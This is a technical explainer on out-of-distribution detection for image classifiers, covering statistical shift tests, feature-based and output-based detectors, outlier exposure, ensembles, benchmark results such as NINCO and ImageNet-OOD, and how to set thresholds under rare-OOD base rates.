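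Another kind of sequential test works like a series of bets. Suppose that 5% of ID inputs fall below a confidence cut-off. The monitor starts with a total of 1, then multiplies it by 1.95 whenever an input falls below the cut-off and by 0.95 otherwise. On ID data the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1, so the expected total stays at 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often anyone checks it.

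If the share of low confidences rises to 15%, the total typically reaches 100 after about 80 inputs. These stakes are too high for the rise from 5% to 6.8% in the ImageNet-OOD example, so the total tends to shrink. Multipliers of 1.36 and 0.98 suit that change better, and detection takes about 1,500 inputs. The total also shrinks during long periods without change, so the operator has to restart it regularly, and each restart adds a 1% risk of a false alarm.

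All these guarantees assume that the inputs are independent, or at least that past inputs don't help to predict the next one. Video frames break this assumption. If a window of 1,000 frames shows 100 objects for ten nearly identical frames each, it holds about as much information as 100 independent images. Chance can then easily produce a gap of 0.10, twice the critical distance for 1,000 inputs. Keeping one frame per object, or one photograph per user, largely solves the problem. If that isn't possible, the operator can set the threshold from past windows that an expert has found to be normal, since those windows contain the same kind of repetition.

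### Very large windows

With a million inputs, the KS test's critical distance at the 1% level is 0.0016, so the test will detect almost any difference, including many that no user would notice. Sun and Lampert count this as a shortcoming because people want warnings only about relevant changes.

The reference also adds error. If it contains 2,000 inputs, its own distribution can easily be off by 0.03 at some confidence value. With a window of 10,000, the simple formula gives a critical distance of 0.016, so errors in the reference alone could cause an alarm. The two-sample version of the test accounts for both sizes by replacing 1/√n with √(1/n + 1/m), where m is the size of the reference, which here raises the critical distance to 0.040. Once the window is much larger than the reference, enlarging it further helps little unless the reference grows too.

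Setting a minimum effect size prevents alarms on trivial changes. The operator could require a KS distance of at least 0.05 as well as statistical significance, after checking on deliberately altered data which kinds of change produce that distance. DataEval does something similar in a test on reconstruction error, the difference between an image and a network's reconstruction of it. The test treats every batch as if it had at most 75 inputs, so the average error must move by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. The cap of 75 was not chosen for confidences, and in a KS test it would require a distance of nearly 0.19.

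Even a clearly visible change can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which most researchers treat as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. In another dataset, the training images showed objects from one range of angles and the test images from the opposite side. The shift-detection tests picked up the difference, but the classifier's accuracy hardly suffered.

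To separate harmless shifts from harmful ones, the researchers trained a second network to tell new inputs from old ones, labelled the inputs it most confidently identified as new, and measured the original classifier's accuracy on them. They report that this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. Because the labelled inputs are the least typical, the result shows whether the shift can cause errors but may overstate how many. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate, but 100 labels can only measure an accuracy of around 84% to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large drop but not a small one.

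## Detectors that use more than the output

The last layer of a classifier discards information. A five-class food classifier built on ResNet-18, for example, would reduce each image's 512 penultimate features to five logits. Many different feature vectors produce the same logits, so a score based on logits can't distinguish them, but a detector that uses the features sometimes can. Other detectors require the developer to retrain the network, train several copies of it or build a separate model.

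Li and colleagues argue that neither these approaches nor the output-based scores fix the underlying problem. They did not test an ensemble of separately trained networks. Their experiments are a good check on the other approaches, although a few support weaker conclusions than the paper draws.

### Distance from the training features

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from the average features of the nearest class, relative to how much the features normally vary. Let h be the input's feature vector, μ꜀ the average for class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is

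−min꜀ (h − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ꜀)

To set it up, the developer runs the training images through the network, averages the features of each class, and computes Σ using the deviations from those averages.

Suppose there are two features and the training set has four pizzas: two slices at (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), and two whole pizzas at (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Their average is (0, 0). The features are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) is a²/4 + b²/0.25. The squared distance is 2 for each training pizza.

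| Input | Ordinary distance from the average | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest training pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| B, at (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 2.50 |
| C, at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.06 |

Input B is closer to the average than A in Euclidean distance, but its second feature is four times as far from the average as any training pizza's. The Mahalanobis detector therefore flags B and accepts A. It also gives C the best possible score, although no training pizza has features like C's. A single average describes a class poorly when its members form two separate groups.

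The nearest-neighbour detector avoids this problem by comparing the input with individual training images. Its score is −‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖, where h₍ₖ₎ is the kth closest training vector. Developers usually scale all vectors to length 1 first, but the table uses unscaled vectors. With k = 1, both B and C are about twice as far from the training data as A.

The drawback is storage. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and a ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features for each, so the stored vectors take up about 10 gigabytes. The Mahalanobis detector needs only the class averages and one covariance matrix, or about 25 megabytes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) also warn in *OpenOOD v1.5*, an enlarged version of the OpenOOD benchmark, that detectors relying on features of individual training samples are vulnerable to privacy attacks, a serious concern with medical images.

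### Residuals and reshaped activations

Training features usually vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which principal component analysis (PCA) can find. Residual methods measure the part of a new feature vector that lies outside those directions. If the detector keeps only the first direction in the pizza example, the residual's length r is the size of the second feature, which is 0.5 for the training pizzas, 2 for B, and 0 for A and C.

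ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the residual with the logits. It adds an imaginary class whose logit is αr, with α chosen so that this logit is as large on average as the top logit of the training images. The probability of the imaginary class depends only on the difference

energy(x) − αr

so this difference can serve as the OOD score. If the training pizzas have an average top logit of 4, then α is 4 / 0.5 = 8. Suppose every input has an energy of 4.19, like the pizza in the first example. A training pizza then scores 0.19, A and C score 4.19, and B scores −11.81. ViM flags B even though its logits are ordinary, but it misses C, as the Mahalanobis detector does.

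Activation shaping alters the features before the last layer computes the logits. ReAct replaces every feature hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c), where c is a fixed cap, and then computes the energy or another output-based score. The idea is that unfamiliar inputs often activate a few features abnormally strongly. Suppose a logit is simply the sum of four features:

- Familiar photograph: 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1
- Unfamiliar photograph: 0.1, 0.2, 3.8, 0.1

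Both sums are 4.2, so the logit doesn't distinguish the photographs. With a cap of 1.2, the familiar photograph's sum stays at 4.2 and the unfamiliar one's drops to 1.6.

ASH removes an input's weakest activations. The ASH-S version then multiplies the rest by e^(S/S′), where S and S′ are the sums of the activations before and after the removal. In this example, removing the weaker half gives logits of 14.3 for the familiar photograph and 11.4 for the unfamiliar one. The familiar photograph's activations are more evenly spread, so removing half of them takes away a larger share of the total and produces a larger multiplier.

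### When the features don't differ

None of these methods can help if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

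To see how common such overlap is, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet networks. Each oracle is a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features using examples of both, an advantage no deployed detector has. The oracles still made errors on new images from the harder OOD sets, which suggests that part of the problem lies in the features and not in the formula applied to them. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some of the remaining images.

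They found a second problem, which affects distances in particular. Most features are irrelevant to any given kind of OOD input, but they all add to the distance. If the features are roughly Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID input with d features averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Input B's second feature adds 16 to its squared distance. This stands out when there are two features and the standard deviation is 2, but it is easily hidden by normal variation when there are 512 features and the standard deviation is 32.

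When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose which directions to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the OOD set. For one vision transformer, the directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and nature photographs considerably worse. An operator who doesn't know what kind of OOD inputs to expect therefore can't choose directions this way.

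Choosing directions from the training images alone can still recover some of the loss. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used PCA to remove the minor directions of the training features. This improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but the distance still fell short of the best scores. They also tested Mahalanobis++, which normalizes the features first. It beat the ordinary version in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on vision transformers. On ImageNet, it was the best of all the scores in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the ordinary version.

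Combining features with logits would help if scores based on each failed on different inputs. Li and colleagues normalized the Mahalanobis score and the MSP and added them. The sum did better than either score alone on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. ViM was similarly inconsistent. If an image of a dog produces the features of a cat, it also produces the logits of a cat, so both parts of a combined score miss it.

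### Retraining with outliers

If the network hasn't learned the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input, a developer can retrain it on examples of such inputs. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = CE(ID image, its label) + α · CE(outlier, 1/K for every label)

CE is cross-entropy, K is the number of labels and α sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly. It is 2.99 for the selfie labelled as pizza with a confidence of 0.826, and would be log 5, or 1.61, if each of the five dishes had a probability of 0.2. Training on many selfies therefore pushes the network's confidence on them down towards 0.2.

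The alternative is to add an "other" label and train the network to assign it to the outliers. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with the MSP of an ordinary network. For the CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in none of the test sets. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they came from the other 800 classes.

| Training data | Method | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | Accuracy on ID images |
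|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP, no outliers | 88.0% | 90.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | "Other" class | 94.8% | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP, no outliers | 80.3% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 88.3% | 81.4% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | "Other" class | 88.9% | 83.7% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP, no outliers | 83.3% | 90.1% | 86.4% |
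| ImageNet-200 | Outlier exposure | 84.5% | 88.2% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | "Other" class | 84.2% | 89.8% | 86.3% |

On near-OOD images, the gains on CIFAR are larger than any that Zhang and colleagues obtained by changing only the score. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, though, the nearest-neighbour detector reached 82.4% in their tests without retraining, slightly more than outlier exposure. The gains mostly disappear on ImageNet-200, where both methods did slightly worse than the MSP on far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 is good because the outliers closely resemble one of the two near-OOD test sets, although the classes differ.

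The experiments by Li and colleagues also show how much this resemblance matters. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Developers of a food app that keeps receiving selfies and receipts can train the classifier on examples of both, but this may not help it detect an unknown dish.

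Outlier exposure can also make the classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with and without it and tested both versions on the same classes under covariate shift, using corrupted images and two collections from other sources. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10%. They argue that training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images also lowers its confidence on unusual pictures of known classes. Their choice of data may have enlarged the effect, because the outliers came from ImageNet, as did many of the pictures in the two other collections. The network may have learned to associate the look of ImageNet photographs with outliers.

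The table shows losses of at most 1.3 percentage points on ordinary ID images, so a developer who checks only the standard test set could miss the larger loss under covariate shift.

Wan and colleagues modify outlier exposure, which trains the network to give every label equal probability on outliers. That target ignores similarities between classes, such as a school bus looking more like a truck than a cat, so their method, AOE, instead trains the network towards a softened copy of its own prediction. On CIFAR-100, AOE raised far-OOD AUROC from 81.4% with ordinary outlier exposure to 86.0%. On ImageNet-200, the increase was only from 88.2% to 89.2%, still below the 90.1% from an ordinary network's MSP.

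### Several networks

A deep ensemble makes use of the variation between random seeds by training several copies of a network and averaging their probabilities. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the copies + disagreement

The first part represents aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Two copies with two labels show the difference.

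| First copy | Second copy | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The average probabilities are the same in both rows. In the first row, the copies all split their probability between classes in a similar way, which suggests an ambiguous input, while in the second, each copy assigns high probability to a different class. A single network's output can't show this difference, so disagreement between copies could help an operator separate ambiguous photographs from unfamiliar ones.

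Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which label is right and shrinks as training data accumulate. It would vanish with unlimited ID data, even though OOD inputs would still exist. They demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Bayesian method to estimate uncertainty in the last layer's weights. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary network.

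The objection is sound for one linear layer on fixed features, because with enough data only one set of weights fits. It is less convincing for deep ensembles, because unlimited pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks would determine a network's answers on such pictures but not on house numbers. Ensemble members with different features could therefore still disagree on house numbers. The experiment didn't test this, since all its features came from the same network.

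Ensembles fail when all the copies learn the same shortcut. If each copy recognises pizza by a dry, round, patterned surface, they will all classify the wall clock as a pizza. Running five copies also takes about five times as much computation per input as running one. Ensembles seem most worthwhile when there is little training data, as in Raina and Schmah's experiments on small sets of digits.

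### A separate model of the data

A developer can also leave the classifier out entirely and train a second model to estimate p(x), the probability density of the training data. An input with a low density would then count as OOD. This sounds like the most direct solution, but Li and colleagues point out that the operator really wants the probability that the input came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio

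p(x if OOD) / p(x if ID)

and a model of the training data estimates only the denominator.

Their example has a single number as input. ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the ID data perfectly is also centred on 0, so it gives 2 and −2 the same density, although −2 is far more likely to be ID. Its AUROC is 86%. A badly wrong model centred on −3 gives higher densities to lower values, which is the right order here, and its AUROC is 92%. If the OOD values were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would do very badly. The best model for detection therefore depends on the OOD data, and a better fit to the ID data doesn't guarantee better detection.

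Li and colleagues found the same conflict in three kinds of model:

- They fitted a bell-shaped cluster to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, which is equivalent to the Mahalanobis detector. Gradually replacing the fitted covariance with the identity matrix made the model fit ID images worse but steadily improved detection of ImageNet-OOD. Ordinary distance from the class averages therefore worked better than Mahalanobis distance for this network and OOD set.
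- They trained RealNVP, a density model for images, on photographs of faces at several sizes, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The worst-fitting models detected poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.
- A diffusion model trained to generate ImageNet pictures was decent at detecting iNaturalist photographs but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy versions, despite never having trained on them.

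Density also depends on details unrelated to what the operator means by "unfamiliar". For example, a training set might be half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, all equally common within their species. A model that learned the frequency of every breed would assign each dog a likelihood 100 times lower than each cat.

Some researchers test for typicality instead of density. Points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions nearly all lie at a distance of about 100 from the centre. A test of distance would therefore flag a point at the centre, even though density is highest there, but a test of the average of the coordinates would not, because the centre's average is perfectly typical. The designer of the test has to choose which properties to check, and this again requires some idea of what the OOD inputs will be like.

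Zhang and colleagues left generative models out of OpenOOD v1.5 because, to their knowledge, none had worked at ImageNet scale and such models were generally less competitive. A density model is therefore not a good first choice for photographs.

### How the families compared in 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on the same data. The table gives the AUROC of some that work on an already trained network, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance between the input and the average of all the training data, which helps cancel out features unrelated to class.

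| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88% | 91% | 76% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84% | 90% | 55% | 74% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 90% | 92% | 77% | 86% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91% | 93% | 71% | 90% |
| ViM | 89% | 93% | 72% | 93% |
| ReAct | 87% | 90% | 77% | 94% |
| ASH | 75% | 78% | 78% | 96% |

ASH was the best of these detectors on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours led on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but did worse than the MSP for ImageNet. Access to the features clearly helped with far-OOD images on ImageNet, but on near-OOD images the best detector beat the MSP by only 2 points. Changing the training helped more. Training the network with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC to 82%.

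ASH and ReAct lost much of their advantage on vision transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance worked better on them than on the ResNet. Pretraining mattered too, as a classifier built on DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels, beat an ordinary transformer of the same design in every detection test. However, even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle in Li and colleagues' experiments had an AUROC on ImageNet-OOD more than 5 points short of perfect.

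Most detectors did much worse on the "full-spectrum" version of the tests, which adds images of known classes in altered styles to the ID data. The MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell from 76% to 61%. The researchers also tuned each detector's settings on OOD images from classes outside the test sets, so the results depend on some knowledge of OOD data.

### Twenty-two scores ranked by statistical tests

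Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, in a study revised in 2026, compare 22 scores, including several newer detectors, to find out when each kind works. Half the scores are computed from the logits or probabilities and half from the penultimate-layer features. The classifiers are VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, and a vision transformer pretrained on other data and fine-tuned. They trained each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its labels merged into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet.

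They measured the distance between each pair of datasets using CLIP features, then used a clustering algorithm, rather than judging by eye, to sort the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups. Images of house numbers, for instance, fell in the middle group for the CIFAR classifiers and the far group for TinyImageNet.

The ranking has three steps:

1. Rank the 22 scores within each combination of dataset, training method and performance measure.
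2. Use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
3. If they do, compare the scores in pairs with Conover's test and report every group of scores that includes the winner and whose members the test can't tell apart.

The last step matters because small differences in AUROC often decide which method a paper declares the winner. These were the scores that appeared most often in the leading groups:

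| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on known classes | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | No consistent leader |
| Middle group | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual length, ViM |

NNGuide adjusts the energy score by the input's similarity to its nearest training images. CTM compares the direction of the feature vector with the directions of the class averages, and fDBD measures how far the features are from the boundaries between classes. Reconstruction error measures how much of a feature vector is lost when PCA compresses it, so it is closely related to the residual. The kernel version first transforms the features nonlinearly. pNML measures how easily the last layer could be refitted to give the input any label.

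The features had no visible advantage over the output for detecting errors on known classes, which agrees with the theory that the MSP suits that task. The features were more useful for OOD images further from the training data, at least on VGG-13.

With 231 pairs of scores, some differences will be significant at the 5% level by chance. When the researchers applied a stricter correction, the leading groups kept all their members but could gain new ones. The evidence for including a score in a leading group is therefore stronger than the evidence for excluding one. Changing the performance measure had less effect. When the researchers used FPR95 instead, the original winner stayed in the leading group in 83% of the OOD comparisons.

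They explain the pattern with neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network's features to cluster tightly around their class averages and of those averages to line up with the last layer's weights. Collapse was strong in VGG-13 and weak in the fine-tuned transformers. When clusters are tight and well separated, comparing an input with class averages or boundaries, as CTM and fDBD do, is informative. Collapse correlated significantly with the ranking for both kinds of network, but this doesn't prove that collapse is the cause.

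If the explanation is right, a developer could predict which detectors will work by measuring collapse on the training data, without any OOD images. The researchers fitted such a predictor to the VGG-13 results and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. It recommended about eight of the 22 scores for each network. The table shows how far the best recommended score fell short of the best of all 22.

| Choice of detector | Near | Middle | Far |
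|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM, the best single choice | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The paper's main result is a 55% to 80% reduction relative to CTM, but this compares CTM alone with the best of about eight shortlisted scores, and even a random shortlist beats CTM by this measure. Relative to random shortlists, the reduction is 36% for the near and middle groups and 65% for the far group. The operator would still have to find the best score on the shortlist. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist, so for now it is useful only for convolutional networks similar to those in the study.

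The study's main results are also limited to fairly small images, two network designs and image classification. It didn't measure the computing resources the detectors need, doesn't cover outlier exposure or ensembles, and tests ReAct and ASH only in an appendix. One of its OOD sets, a resized version of the LSUN scene collection, is among those that Zhang and colleagues excluded because visible artefacts make detection trivial.

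Feature-based scores may have a larger advantage on medical images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that these scores perform best on OpenMIBOOD, a set of medical imaging benchmarks from 2025. They also cite an earlier study of medical classifiers by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, in which no score beat the MSP across all sources of failure. The two findings are compatible if the earlier study also counted errors on familiar images. A clinic could use a feature-based score to flag unfamiliar scans and the MSP to flag doubtful diagnoses, each with its own cut-off.

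### From access and expected shift to a shortlist

The table is a starting point and can't identify a single best detector, because the ranking changed with the network in every large comparison. An operator should test two or three candidates from the relevant row alongside the MSP, which requires nothing extra and provides a baseline for judging whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

| What the operator has | Inputs to catch | Detectors to try first |
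|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | Errors on known classes, or any OOD inputs | MSP, GEN |
| Logits of a convolutional network | New classes similar to known ones | Energy, maximum logit |
| Features of a convolutional network | New classes similar to known ones | NNGuide, relative Mahalanobis distance |
| Features of a convolutional network | Clearly different inputs | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide; for ImageNet-sized tasks, also ASH and ReAct |
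| Features of a fine-tuned vision transformer | Any OOD inputs | ViM, PCA or kernel PCA reconstruction error, Mahalanobis++ |
| The ability to retrain, and examples of the expected OOD inputs | More inputs like those examples | Outlier exposure or an "other" class, with an accuracy test under covariate shift |
| Little training data and computing power to spare | Unfamiliar inputs among ambiguous ones | Disagreement within an ensemble |

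## Testing a detector, setting its threshold and acting on an alarm

Once an operator has two or three candidate detectors, the next step is to test them on inputs like those the deployed system will receive. The choice of test images can reverse the detectors' ranking.

### Building the test sets

The operator should list the failures they expect in use and collect examples of each. For the food classifier, the list might look like this.

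| Test set | Examples | What the detector should do |
|---|---|---|
| New classes close to known ones | Dishes that are not on the label list | Flag |
| New classes unlike known ones | Selfies, receipts | Flag |
| Known classes with a changed appearance | Pizza under coloured light | Flag only if the label is wrong |
| Faulty inputs | Black frames, heavy blur | Flag |
| Ambiguous ID inputs | Two known dishes on one plate | Flag, if the app has a use for the alarm |
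| Ordinary ID inputs | Recent photographs of known dishes | Accept |

A single average over all these sets would hide most of what the operator needs to know. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on ImageNet classifiers separately for several kinds of unusual input. These are some of the AUROCs for a vision transformer.

| Score | New classes | Corrupted images | Images with several known objects |
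|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91% | 79% | 72% |
| ViM | 96% | 80% | 68% |
| Mahalanobis distance, averaged over all layers | 89% | 96% | 26% |

The Mahalanobis distance was by far the best of the three on corrupted images, but it scored images with several known objects as more typical than ordinary images. A control set from the same photo collection had only one of the chosen classes in each image. All the detectors performed near chance on this set, so the source of the photographs doesn't explain the results in the last column. The corruptions were all at maximum strength, and fainter ones would be harder to detect.

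Someone also has to decide which images count as new classes. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea et al., 2024) describes a scene classifier that labels an ImageNet picture of an alp "mountain" and a picture of a mountain tent "campsite". Both pictures would usually count as OOD because they come from another dataset, although most users would be happy with the labels. The paper instead sorts ImageNet's classes by meaning into ID, near-OOD and far-OOD. For a food app, two people could check each test image against the label list before any detector scores it, and move the images they disagree about to the ambiguous set.

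### NINCO and the cost of contaminated test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues built their dataset, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), after finding objects from ImageNet classes in most of the standard OOD sets for ImageNet. The two worst sets were Places, where 59.5% of the images they could judge contained such objects, and Species, a collection of animals, plants and fungi, where 57.0% did.

This much contamination makes the FPR95 hard to interpret. If 57% of a test set is really ID and the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, even a perfect detector will appear to accept 54% of the "OOD" images. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for the MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

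To build NINCO, the researchers checked the definition of every candidate class and looked at every image themselves. Because 1,000 labels are too many to remember, they displayed a vision transformer's top five labels beside each image. They discarded any image that contained, or might have contained, an in-distribution object, which left 64 classes.

Results for individual classes varied enormously. The best detector on average, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted these shares of some of the hardest classes:

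| New class | Share accepted | Known class most often confused with it |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Doughnut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

The pictures contain enough information to tell at least some of these apart. A similar transformer, trained with a much longer list of labels that includes fur seals, labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals correctly. An operator should therefore report the results for each new class as well as the average, especially for classes where a miss would do harm.

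NINCO comes with 17 sets of simple synthetic images, which the researchers call unit tests. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. On a ConvNeXt network, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white or grey image, while the MSP accepted none. A covered lens produces this kind of input. Once a test has revealed this weakness, a few lines of code can fix it by rejecting blank images before they reach the classifier.

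### ImageNet-OOD and the source of the pictures

Even a clean test set can mislead if the new classes come from a different website than the ID ones. Their pictures may differ in style, framing or resolution, and a detector can score well by reacting to those differences. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove this covariate shift so that only the semantic shift remained.

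They took their images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the standard 1,000 classes come, so that both sets had been collected in the same way. They removed those 1,000 classes and every broader or narrower category in the WordNet hierarchy. They also removed all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. "Herbivore", for example, contains pictures of cattle but isn't listed as a category above "cattle". They then spent about 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, which ruled out viola, for example, because it looks too much like violin. They spent another six hours removing mislabelled images.

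The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O contains hand-checked images of new classes from a different source. In the last column, the detector has to separate correctly classified ID images from both misclassified ID images and images of new classes.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors and new classes, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
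| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |

ASH-B, a version of the activation-shaping method ASH, led the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O and trailed it slightly on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer detectors respond more to covariate shift than to new classes. When they compared ImageNet-OOD directly with artistic renditions of known classes, ViM had an AUROC of 36%, so it usually rated the renditions as less familiar than the images of new classes. The MSP was much closer to chance, at 48%.

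They also tested detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so every detector should perform at chance. But the detectors flagged blurred images as OOD and rated noisy images as more typical than clean ones. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images stayed near chance, which suggests that they contain no similar visual cue.

NINCO reports better results for the newer methods, with most feature-based detectors clearly beating the MSP on a pretrained transformer. Many of NINCO's images come from iNaturalist, so the detectors may have benefited from a difference in source. But the two papers also used different networks, and neither separates the two explanations. ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, so it can't be used to test how a detector handles an unlisted breed of dog. An operator can avoid the source problem by collecting images of both known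 and new classes from the app's own users.

### Setting a threshold from ID data

The operator can set the cut-off for any score as for the MSP, by placing it where it rejects the chosen share of held-out ID inputs. If k of these inputs fall below the cut-off, the random error in the false-alarm rate is roughly 1/√k of the rate itself. With 2,000 photographs and a target of 5%, k is 100, so the true rate is probably between 4% and 6%. With a target of 0.1%, only two photographs fall below the cut-off, and the estimate is nearly useless. The operator would need about 100,000 photographs to get the same relative precision as with the 5% target.

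An acceptable overall rate can also hide a much higher rate for a particular class. If soups make up a tenth of the photographs, a cut-off that flags 23% of soups and 3% of everything else flags 5% overall.

*Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) instead sets the threshold to accept 95% of the ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly, since rejecting a misclassified input does no harm. This requires labelled ID data but still no OOD examples.

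The operator then uses OOD test images to measure how many the detector accepts at the chosen threshold. These should not be the same images that the operator used to choose the detector or tune its settings, or the result will look too good. Small test sets also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a detector flags all 50 test images of a dangerous new class, it could still accept as many as about 6% of all images of that class.

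### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and its threshold rejects 5% of ID inputs and accepts 60% of OOD inputs. This is better than the MSP's result with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-OOD.

- The detector catches 400 OOD inputs and misses 600.
- It also rejects 5% of the 999,000 ID inputs, which makes 49,950 false alarms.
- Of the 50,350 alarms in total, 400 are OOD, or 0.8%.

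The same detector with the same threshold gives very different results at other base rates.

| OOD inputs per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 49,995 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 49,950 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 49,500 | 7.5% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 47% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row. Researchers often test on sets with a large share of OOD images, so an operator who looks only at published results may be surprised by how few alarms are genuine.

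We can see the effect of moving the threshold by assuming that ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the 5% threshold gives the results above. The AUROC is then 84%.

| ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | 999 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 175 | 9,990 | 1.7% |
| 5% | 400 | 49,950 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 709 | 199,800 | 0.4% |

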